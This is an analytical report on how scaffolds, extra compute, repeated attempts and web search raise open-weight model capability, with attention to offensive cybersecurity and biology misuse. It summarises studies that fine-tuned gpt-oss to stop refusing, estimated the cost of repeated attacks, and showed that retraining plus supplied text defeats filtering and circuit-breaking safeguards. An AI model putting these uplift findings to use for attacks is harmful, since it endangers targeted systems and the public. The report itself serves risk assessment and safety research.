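ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which players have to discover the rules themselves. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

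The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface. It sends back the model's earlier inputs and visible replies, including any notes, but discards its private reasoning and deletes the oldest turns when the context fills up. The Provider Adapter uses the context management designed by the model's provider. For Astra, it keeps the private reasoning and replaces old turns with summaries. ARC Prize's testing policy leaves web search and code execution off by default, so those tools don't explain the gap.

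| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. The gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low setting. At each setting, the Provider Adapter runs cost between 40% and 66% as much as the Standard ones. With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model with its reasoning switched off does more of its working in the visible reply, which this harness keeps. Each score comes from a single run, but chance is very unlikely to produce gaps this large at every setting.

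TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is therefore with Astra's 62.7% in that harness, rather than the 99.9% that many people used. Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol in the same harness, and the better harness added another 37.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July. On the public set of games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI attributed the low score to the discarded reasoning, which meant the model had to work out the game again after every move, and to the truncation, which hid its older moves. OpenAI has an interest in this explanation, and it reported only the combined effect of the two changes.

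Lencevicius tested summaries and notes without replaying the model's reasoning, using Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games. The Provider Adapter scored 63 points higher than the Standard harness. Summaries alone recovered 43% of that gap, and summaries together with an invitation to take notes recovered 86%. Each configuration was run only once per game, so the exact shares could easily change. Still, any programmer can add summaries and notes to a scaffold, and in these runs they closed most of the gap.

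The ARC results are therefore a poor measure of what a model loses outside its developer's product. The Standard harness discards information that almost any finished product would keep, and outsiders have reached very high scores with their own software. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when run in a harness built by Nvidia. Karten and colleagues report an improvement from 30% to 95.5% with Prime Agent, but they took the lower figure from published results and caution that the comparison does not isolate the harness's effect. Prime Agent also lets the model write and run code, which neither of ARC Prize's two harnesses does by default.

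### Measuring a home advantage

A model can score higher in its developer's scaffold simply because that scaffold is good. To show that the model and scaffold suit each other, a study also has to test other companies' models in that scaffold. The home advantage is how much more the developer's model gains from switching to it than the other models do.

Zhang and colleagues list two cases in which a model scored higher in its own developer's scaffold, the software that runs it as a coding agent. Grok 4 fixed 58.6% of a set of software bugs in SWE-agent and 72–75% in a scaffold from its developer, xAI. On a harder set, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% in a standardised scaffold to 55.4% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Both gains could come from training the model together with the scaffold or just from the scaffold being better software.

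*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long projects, such as building a game or researching a company, which took about 90 tool calls on average. For ten of these projects, it ran six models both in its own scaffold and in the software kits that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for building agents. The scores are percentages of the marking criteria.

| Model | AgencyBench's scaffold | Anthropic's kit | OpenAI's kit |
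|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |

Claude gained 20.5 points in Anthropic's kit, while the other five models gained 1.8 on average, a home advantage of almost 19 points. GPT-5.2 gained 1.3 points in OpenAI's kit, while the others lost 3.3 on average, a home advantage of between 4 and 5 points.

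This is the best evidence in these studies that a model and its native scaffold can suit each other, but the sample is only ten projects, so a single project going from complete failure to complete success moves a model's average by 10 points. The average for the other five models also combines different results. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, both open-weight, gained 10.6 and 8.6 points in Anthropic's kit, about half of Claude's gain. Measured against those two alone, Claude's home advantage shrinks to 11 points. All six models are also several generations old.

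### Native scaffolds against a free one

*Beyond Final Scores*, a larger comparison from August 2026, found almost no advantage for models running in their own developer's scaffold. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code worked on 36 tasks in machine learning, program optimisation and related areas, with 2 to 12 hours for each. Every model made three attempts at each task in Claude Code, in its native scaffold and in the open-source OpenCode. (Claude Code is the native scaffold for Opus.) The overall scores below, on a scale of 0 to 1, are means of the published category averages, weighted by the number of tasks in each category.

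| Model | Measure | Claude Code | Codex or Kimi Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Average of three | 0.739 | – | 0.736 |
| | Best of three | 0.790 | – | 0.825 |
| GPT-5.5 | Average of three | 0.663 | 0.682 | 0.678 |
| | Best of three | 0.772 | 0.763 | 0.761 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | Average of three | 0.587 | 0.642 | 0.632 |
| | Best of three | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.724 |

On average, each model scored slightly higher in its native scaffold than in OpenCode, but never by more than 0.01. The largest difference in best-of-three scores was 0.035, with Opus doing better in OpenCode than in Claude Code. The models ranked in the same order in every scaffold. Kimi's average score fell by 0.055 when it moved from its native scaffold to Claude Code, but its best results fell only slightly. This suggests that Claude Code made Kimi less reliable without much reducing what it could achieve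 at its best.

Differences for particular kinds of task were larger, but they didn't consistently favour the native scaffold. It had the highest average in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and task type, and picking the winners at random would give between 4 and 5 on average. On the four tasks that involved programming graphics processors, GPT-5.5's best-of-three score was 0.476 in OpenAI's Codex and 0.727 in OpenCode. With so few tasks, one or two bad runs may explain much of that gap.

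Prime Agent also performed about as well as the model developers' own scaffolds. Karten and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 in both Prime Agent and Claude Code, and GPT-5.6 Sol in both Prime Agent and Codex, on nine tests involving long documents or long tasks. Prime Agent scored higher in 12 of the 18 comparisons. Most of the differences were small, the paper gives no margins of error, and the researchers were testing their own product.

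The ARC and August results differ so much partly because models in the August study could recover more of what they lost. In the ARC games, a model has to work out the rules and carry them forward, but the Standard harness discards most of the context where it might have recorded them. In the August study, every scaffold had its own context management. The researchers also told the models to save every version of their work and keep a journal of their experiments, so a model that lost part of its conversation could read the journal. Without the journal, the small differences in that study might have been larger.

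### What this means for open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can often download its native scaffold too. Moonshot, for example, publishes Kimi Code alongside its Kimi models, so users keep any benefit of training the two together. In the August study, moving Kimi from Kimi Code to OpenCode lowered its score by only about 0.01 on average.

Retaining the model's reasoning should also be easier with a downloaded model, which writes it on a machine the user controls. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning and lets customers carry it forward only through OpenAI's interface. The Duck, an open-source scaffold, is meant to send the reasoning back to the model at every turn. Lencevicius reports that all three winners at the latest stage of a public ARC-AGI-3 competition, which runs open-weight models offline, built on the Duck. But one competitor found that in the standard version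 of the code, the reasoning never reached the model. Another took a Duck-based scaffold and added changes meant to improve it, one at a time, and almost none raised the score.

Similar mistakes can go unnoticed even in careful research. In one part of *Continual-ARC*, the software connecting Prime Agent to the games pointed to the wrong Python installation, and several of Prime Agent's built-in skills, including the one for updating its memory, failed to load. The models could still save notes another way. People who assemble their own product have to notice and fix faults like these themselves, which a company selling a finished product does for its customers.

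The developers of open-weight models may also train them to work with popular scaffolds made by other companies. GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 did well in Anthropic's kit, and *AgencyBench* suggests such training and the kit's carefully structured instructions as possible reasons. The scores alone can't distinguish between the two. Kimi-K2-Thinking lost 5.9 points in the same kit, so the kit doesn't help every open-weight model.

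If no existing scaffold suits a model, the user can change either one. Co-training protects a closed model because outsiders cannot alter its weights, but anyone with an open model's weights can train it further in a scaffold of their choice. Adapting the scaffold requires no training. In an experiment in *Beyond Final Scores*, Claude Opus 4.8 studied LongCat-2.0's work on three tasks and revised LongCat's instructions and automatic checks four times. LongCat's average score rose by 0.12 on those tasks and by 0.06 on others of the same type. The revised scaffold also helped GPT-5.5 slightly on that type of task, but it brought no clear improvement on unrelated tasks.

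These benchmarks test puzzle games, software projects and long documents, but none measures misuse. Any advantage a model gets from its developer's own product on these tasks may not carry over to harmful ones. Context management should matter most in long projects that depend on facts the model worked out earlier. It matters much less when the model can answer a question in a single reply, because there is no earlier work to lose.

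## What do longer reasoning and repeated attempts add, and who can pay for them?

Someone who runs a downloaded model has to pay for the computing power the model uses while working on a task. Researchers call this test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computing power used in training.

There are four main ways to spend it:

- Longer reasoning: the model writes more working text before it answers or acts.
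- More steps: the scaffold allows more rounds of tool calls before it stops the run.
- Parallel attempts with a vote: several copies of the model answer independently, and the most common answer wins.
- Repeated attempts with a checker: the model keeps trying until a test confirms that an attempt has worked.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model has a chance p of solving a task in one attempt, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* With p = 5%, ten attempts give about a 40% chance of success and fifty give about 92%.

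Those percentages only help someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Ten attempts will include the right answer about 97% of the time, and a checker would find it. But a vote among many attempts will almost always pick the wrong answer, because it is more common. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves this result and reports that accuracy on International Mathematical Olympiad problems fell once the number of votes went above 15.

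### Why real curves flatten

Measured success usually rises more slowly than the formula predicts, partly because tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a model might average 5% on a test because it has a 10% chance of solving each of half the tasks and no chance on the rest. After fifty attempts at each task, it will have solved nearly all of that first half, so its overall score levels off at about 50% instead of reaching the 92% the formula predicts.

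Schaeffer and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in two sets of data, one from older open models attempting 128 maths problems and the other from 159 prompts meant to make leading models give harmful answers. On each problem or prompt, the chance of success approached 100% exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average approached it much more slowly because a few very hard cases held it down. One model, Llama 3 8B, gave a harmful answer to every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, so it had no very hard cases left over. Its average did not flatten in the same way, which supports the explanation.

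Attempts by the same model also tend to contain the same mistakes, which makes voting among them less useful. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), N attempts count as only N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0.3, eight votes count as about 2.6 independent ones, and adding more votes can't raise that above about 3.3.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) takes the same correction from survey statistics, where a pollster learns less from interviewing ten members of one family than from ten strangers. It also shows that correlation between attempts overlaps with variation in task difficulty. A model that has just failed a task is more likely than average to fail it again, simply because the task is probably hard.

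Training can make repeated attempts less useful. According to *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling* (2025), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning often leave a model with only a few strategies. When none of them suits the task, finding one that does may take an impractical number of attempts.

### Checking the result and starting again

Repeated attempts are useful only if the user can check the result and return to the starting point after a failure. Software tasks often meet both conditions, because tests can check a program and the user can restore a copy on their own computer as often as necessary. Laboratory work mostly meets neither, since an experiment may take weeks to show whether it worked and uses up materials each time.

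In cybersecurity, how much repeated attempts help depends on the target. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environments that an attacker can reset or duplicate from those where the effects of earlier attempts persist. An attacker can retry as often as they like on a program file on their own machine, but may get only one real chance at a login page that locks an account after several failures.

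Repeated attempts can greatly increase the chance of success. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. If that is its true success rate and the attempts are independent, someone who could reset the system and try up to five times would succeed about 83% of the time, compared with 30% for someone with a single attempt.

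Each attempt on a live system also gives its defenders another chance to detect the attack. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites the view of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. In tests on simulated company networks, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that models left warning signs when defences were active. It also found that their results varied greatly between runs, so an attacker would want many attempts.

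Most published tests leave this out. The simulated networks used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lack some security features that real networks have. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that relevant tests probably need human defenders who can detect and counter an attack, although such tests cost much more to build.

### Two studies from 2025

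Wei and colleagues, led from Princeton University, studied how much an attacker could improve an open-weight model on a small budget. They used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and 36 test problems from a security competition for high-school students. The model solved 58% of them in a single attempt. The researchers then allowed themselves eight hours of computing on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, and estimated that this time would cost less than $36.

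The study tested five kinds of improvement, including repeated attempts, more steps per attempt and further training on the model's own successes. The best result within the budget came from having the model revise its own instructions after each failure. It then solved over 81% of the problems, a relative improvement of more than 40% over the starting score. This worked better than repeated attempts alone, but it requires an environment that can be reset.

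Improvements made before an attack would still help when the attacker has only one chance. But they used more computing power, since the researchers had to collect practice problems and test each change. After further training, with ten passes through just 33 successful runs, the model did better on its first attempt at the practice problems but produced less varied solutions, so extra attempts helped it less.

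Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found much smaller gains. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss model, they fine-tuned it to do as well as possible on biology and cybersecurity. Letting many copies of the model vote did not improve its score on multiple-choice questions about practical biology. This would be expected if the model lacked the knowledge, because voting cannot add it.

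The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level security challenges. This number comes from fitting the formula 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α) to the results of fewer attempts and extending the curve, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts. The exponent α allows for attempts that resemble one another. If α were 0.5, 100 attempts would be worth only 10 independent ones. A small error in α would change the estimate considerably, so 367 is better read as "hundreds".

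The two studies are compatible. Wei and colleagues used a model that could already solve most of their fairly easy problems, so another attempt had a good chance of success. Most of the professional challenges were much harder for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues thought hundreds of attempts might be feasible for well-resourced attackers working on their own copy of the software, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

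### How newer models use larger budgets

Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones make better use of long runs. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, recent models made productive use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

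AISI found that success rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled, so each further gain is more expensive than the last. In its example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is a little over 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take about another 50 million tokens.

The token budget also affects the estimated length of the tasks a model can complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, the best current models can complete security tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, with 80% reliability. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to 14 hours. No model completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours with fewer than 30 million tokens.

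McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested models on tasks outside security. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added almost nothing. The gain on SWE-Bench Pro, a software test, was just 0.3 points, but the study slightly less than doubled the roughly 16 million tokens that evaluators already allow. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and does little where feedback is weak or absent.

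McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs, each a tenth as long. They counted the ten short runs as a success if at least one was right.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 67.3% | 70.1% |
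| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The largest gains are on the two tests where the model only answers a question. A real user would find these gains the hardest to obtain, because the researchers had an answer key, which someone asking for medical advice lacks. Longer tasks need more work within each attempt, so splitting the budget across attempts helped less. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long run, though this part of the study had only twelve problems.

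Another experiment, which let models submit as many answers as they liked, also showed the value of a checker. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and 9 points when they did not. Even the 9-point figure overstates the gain, because it counts cases in which the model gave the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one.

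*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) uses a simple mathematical model to compare voting with longer reasoning on the same total budget. It assumes that longer reasoning reduces the failure rate from about 16% towards a minimum of 8%. Voting then does better when the correlation between attempts is 0.2 or less, and longer reasoning does better when it is 0.5 or more. The exact crossover depends on the assumed numbers, but the rest of the evidence fits the general pattern that voting helps most when a model makes different mistakes each time.

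### Do open-weight models benefit too?

McFadyen and colleagues tested only models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) also tested open-weight models in *Beyond Success Rate*, using 39 security challenges from public competitions. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% with a spending limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4% with a limit of $2.10. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% with the higher limit.

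The extra money therefore closed more than half the gap, but DeepSeek's model averaged 145 tool calls per attempt, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. The extra calls matter little on a private copy of a program, but on a monitored system they would give defenders more to notice. The challenges have also been public for years, so some solutions may have been in the models' training data.

Spending more did not help with every kind of security work. In a defensive test where models searched logs to investigate a recorded break-in, doubling V4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. Kassianik and colleagues concluded that choosing the right searches mattered more than the size of the budget.

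### High-effort modes and their open counterparts

Besides letting users set a model's reasoning effort, OpenAI, Google and xAI sold modes in 2025 that explore several lines of reasoning at once and combine them into one answer. At launch, these modes (GPT-5 pro, Gemini Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy) came with subscriptions costing roughly $200 to $300 a month. The companies have described only in general terms how the modes combine the lines of reasoning.

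Running several copies of an open-weight model and counting their answers as votes takes little code. *Model Capability Dominates* describes such a system for a mathematics competition. It ran on a single H100 without outside services and had five hours for the whole set of problems. With the smaller gpt-oss model, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 32 lowered the score from 31 to 26, because each attempt had less time. Telling the copies to use different strategies, which should have made their mistakes less alike, did not help either.

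Choosing the best of several answers is harder when the most common one can't be found by counting, as with essays or plans. A second model can act as the judge. In a small pilot by McFadyen and colleagues, such a judge achieved much of the gain that an answer key would have given on some benchmarks. But when Wallace and colleagues had gpt-oss propose several next steps in a security challenge and pick the best itself, its score hardly improved. If providers have trained their models specifically to compare and combine answers, a setup built from downloadable weights will miss some of the benefit, but none of these studies measures how much.

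### What the same budget covers on rented hardware

A server with eight H100s costs almost $36 an hour at the price Wei and colleagues used. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so one can hold a 32-billion-parameter model, which takes up about 64 GB in the usual 16-bit format.

If Kimi K3 is at least as large as Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, it needs far more memory. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights would take up at least about 500 GB. Together with the memory needed for the text being processed, that would fill most of the server's memory. For $36, a user could therefore run either eight copies of the smaller model or one copy of Kimi K3 for an hour.

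Which is the better buy depends on how often each model succeeds. Suppose the smaller one has a 5% chance per attempt and the larger one 30%. Reaching a 92% chance of success takes about fifty attempts with the smaller model but only seven with the larger, so the larger one is cheaper unless each of its attempts costs more than seven times as much. If the smaller model has no chance at all, as with the hardest tasks, its low price is irrelevant. (A single copy can also work on many attempts at once, so the true cost per attempt depends heavily on how busy the user keeps the server.)

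Users can avoid renting a server by paying a hosting company per token, as Kassianik and colleagues did for their open-weight models. The cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was much better value than the larger V4 Pro. With a limit of about $0.80 per attempt, Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges at $1.03 per solve. Pro, with a limit of $0.75, solved 43.9% at $3.78 per solve. Pro made only 21 tool calls per attempt, compared with 96 for Flash, so it may often have reached its spending limit before it could finish, and a higher limit might have reversed the ranking.

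Almost anyone could pay these sums. Longer tasks cost more, because the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly with the time a person would take. AISI estimates that a task that takes a person an hour needs millions of tokens, and one that takes a week needs billions. Its own 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each on average. At that price, the 367 attempts estimated for gpt-oss would cost about $3,670 per challenge, which many criminal groups could afford if they had a private copy of the target to practise on.

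## Which misuse-relevant tasks does live web search help with?

A web search may find a fact that is missing from a model's weights, which more computing power cannot supply. Search is most useful for facts newer than the model's training data, documents too obscure for the model to have memorised, and details about a particular person or organisation. It helps much less with reasoning, long planning or practical skill. For example, someone restoring an old water pump can have a model search for the manufacturer's manual, but the model still has to work out from the manual why the pump leaks, and the owner has to fit the new seal.

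This division doesn't hold when somebody has already published the answer, because a model that can't solve a problem may find the solution online. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a safety report on a product that browses the web and operates a computer, calls this contamination, since a model can then score well on a reasoning test without doing the reasoning. Where this was a concern, OpenAI plotted only the results of models without browsing.

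A misuser would not care whether a model worked out an answer or copied it. But anyone can use a search engine, so a model's search tool adds to marginal risk only to the extent that it finds, reads or combines pages better than the user could alone. If the answer is on one page that is easy to find and understand, the tool adds very little.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

The clearest evidence that search helps with some kinds of misuse more than others comes from the gpt-oss study of August 2025, in which Wallace and colleagues tried to make OpenAI's own open-weight model as dangerous as they could. They assumed a misuser with technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. To simulate this misuser, they trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, another to do well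 in biology with a web browser, and a third to do well in security with a command line and a browser.

The main biology tests covered practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, mistakes in laboratory protocols, and long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them, while the biology version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The biology version still did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols, although the researchers had created extra training material for this skill.

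Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the end of refusals, without separating the two, so their statement doesn't show how much search contributed by itself. This matters for interpreting the zero on the long-form test, because a model that refuses every question will improve greatly once it starts answering, with or without a browser. They trained with a browser because OpenAI's earlier work had found that browsing substantially improved results on biology tests.

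They also limited how much the model could copy. For one protocol test, they blocked sites that publish protocols. For another, they asked scientists with doctorates to write out procedures they had used that were not available online, then introduce an error into each. A model could still search for background reading, but it could not look up the original procedure and compare the two. These precautions make the results better evidence of skill, but the results may understate how much search would help in ordinary use, when nobody blocks the relevant pages.

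OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to use a browser before releasing it, which made it hard to choose a fair comparison. Without browsing, gpt-oss was not a large advance in biology, since on most of the tests at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well. The strongest version of gpt-oss had a browser and extra biology training, but the other open-weight models had neither, so comparing them with it would exaggerate what the release of gpt-oss added.

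To estimate how well an existing open-weight model would do with search, the researchers tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that searches the web and writes reports. A press report and posts by Perplexity's chief executive implied that it ran on DeepSeek R1, with either added software or further training for browsing. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, the strongest versions of gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing, and about the same as OpenAI's closed model o3.

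Perplexity's product is an imperfect substitute for an open-weight model with a browser. The researchers couldn't retrain it, so it may have done worse than R1 would if a misuser retrained it. But it also used the company's search service, which someone with only the weights would have to replace. The gap of 3 to 5 points could therefore be too large or too small. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the other open-weight models by not giving them the same training and tools.

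Search made almost no difference on cybersecurity tasks. The researchers trained the model on 264 practice challenges, in which it had to find hidden text by breaking into a program or decoding a file. They blocked sites with published solutions and most pages that mentioned a challenge by name. Even after training, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something helpful by browsing in only 4%. If both figures are shares of all attempts, browsing helped in roughly 15% of the attempts that used it. These figures are approximate because another model judged the attempts from their records.

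The released gpt-oss also never refused a request in the security tests, so both main sources of improvement in biology were missing. This helps explain why the extra training helped so little. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every version scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

In the records, most failures had little to do with missing information. The model wasted time on slow commands, made mistakes with its tools, guessed too early and abandoned approaches that were working, and web search would not have fixed these problems. The stronger agents described in earlier sections make better use of long runs, so missing facts may hold them back more often than they did gpt-oss.

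The 4% figure is also limited to practice challenges, which normally come with everything needed to solve them. Someone attacking a real company may need to know which software it uses, whether a newly announced flaw affects that software, and who works there. Much of that information is too recent or too specific to be in a model's weights. To measure skill, the researchers also had to block published solutions, which were the pages most likely to help. A real attacker exploiting a known flaw could read whatever others had published about it.

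OpenAI judged that o3 did not reach its "High" level of capability in biology, which means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. It later treated ChatGPT agent, a related model with a browser and a command line, as if it had reached that level. OpenAI described this as a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice in this way. ChatGPT agent also used a new model along with its new tools, so the comparison doesn't show that browsing was the reason for the change in rating.

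### Search can restore knowledge that developers left out

A developer can try to make an open-weight model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. OpenAI did some of this for gpt-oss by filtering out hazardous biosecurity text and using only about half as much material from several biology datasets. To see whether this had an effect, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced. They found gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

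O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered much more thoroughly in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data with and without text about biology that could be misused. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The filtering and checking took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

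To measure what knowledge the filtered models lacked, the researchers had to correct for a flaw in the standard multiple-choice test, where picking the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a version of the test that never showed the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general abilities. Further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out restored much less of the knowledge than it did in models with other safeguards.

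The same models did well once they could read the relevant facts. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert to answer from memory but trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. With the abstract in context, the filtered models answered well, as did the unfiltered one, so the filter had removed facts from the weights but left the models able to read and use them.

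Someone who connects a filtered model to a search tool could therefore replace some of the missing knowledge without changing the weights. But O'Brien and colleagues gave each model a passage that contained the answer, and did not test live search. A model searching the web has to write a useful query, find the right document and ignore the wrong ones. A model that has little information about a subject may do all of these badly. For example, it may not produce the technical term that would bring up the right paper.

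O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can give a model a search tool can usually search without the model. If one abstract makes the answer obvious to a non-expert, the model adds little by reading it first. This argument is persuasive for questions like the ones in their test, but weaker when the answer depends on combining many papers or understanding papers that a non-expert can't follow. Their test didn't require such work, and their models were too small to provide much evidence about it.

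Another safeguard, circuit breaking, did stop models from using the supplied passages. It trains a model to scramble its internal processing of a harmful subject, so the model can't make sense of text on that subject. Combining circuit breaking with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either did alone. But none of the models withstood further training combined with a supplied passage, and a person with the weights can do both.

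A model's ability to use supplied text could be an advantage for a hosted product. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep sensitive biology knowledge out of the weights and connect the model to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. With an open-weight model, this works only for information that is not already on the public web.

### Two studies of novices

Testing a model alone cannot show whether it would give a person useful help. Two studies published in 2026 measured this by comparing novices who could use large language models (LLMs) with novices who had only the internet. One found a large benefit on computer-based tasks, while the other found no clear benefit on physical laboratory tasks in its main result.

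Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments for the computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Ten without a science background answered written questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and most did a single longer task either with or without LLMs. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those working without LLMs could search the web but had to avoid search engines' AI summaries.

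The paper describes novices with LLMs as 4.16 times more accurate, but this number appears to be an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, while the odds rose from about 1:19 to about 1:5. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is wide, from 2.63 to 6.87, but even the lower end is a substantial improvement.

The results below are average scores on three of the eight sets of tasks. The experts could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues.

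| Task set | Novices without LLMs | Novices with LLMs | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

These scores can't show what search contributed, because the people with LLMs also had Gemini Deep Research, a Google product that searches the web and writes a report. They could use it once an hour and switch freely between it and the other models. To isolate the effect of search, the researchers would have needed another group with the same models but no search tools.

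Indirect evidence on the role of search is mixed. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, models working alone averaged 41.1%, almost exactly the same as novices who had LLMs, while novices with full web access but no LLM scored only 10.4%. The models answered each question once in a standard multiple-choice format, apparently without a search tool. If so, the knowledge in their weights was enough to match the assisted novices.

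The Long-Form Virology task suggests a larger role for search. The researchers gave participants the scientific paper they most needed, and the LLMs' usual advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues think this is because participants only had to interpret the relevant research, not find it. If so, finding documents is an important part of how LLMs help novices. But this single result is weak evidence, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for human participants and some models refused to help.

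When asked which form of help was most useful, 35% of participants chose explanations of concepts, 25% chose finding information, and only 12% chose spotting errors. But after analysing their written responses, Zhang and colleagues concluded that corrected errors might explain more of the improvement than either explanations or information gathering. If they are right, much of the benefit came from a model's ability to recognise mistakes, which search does not supply.

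In the laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to work with or without LLMs for 39 four-hour sessions. Participants used non-pathogenic materials and had to complete five tasks representing the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Both groups could search the web and watch videos, but they had no teacher, and the researchers did not tell them which materials to use.

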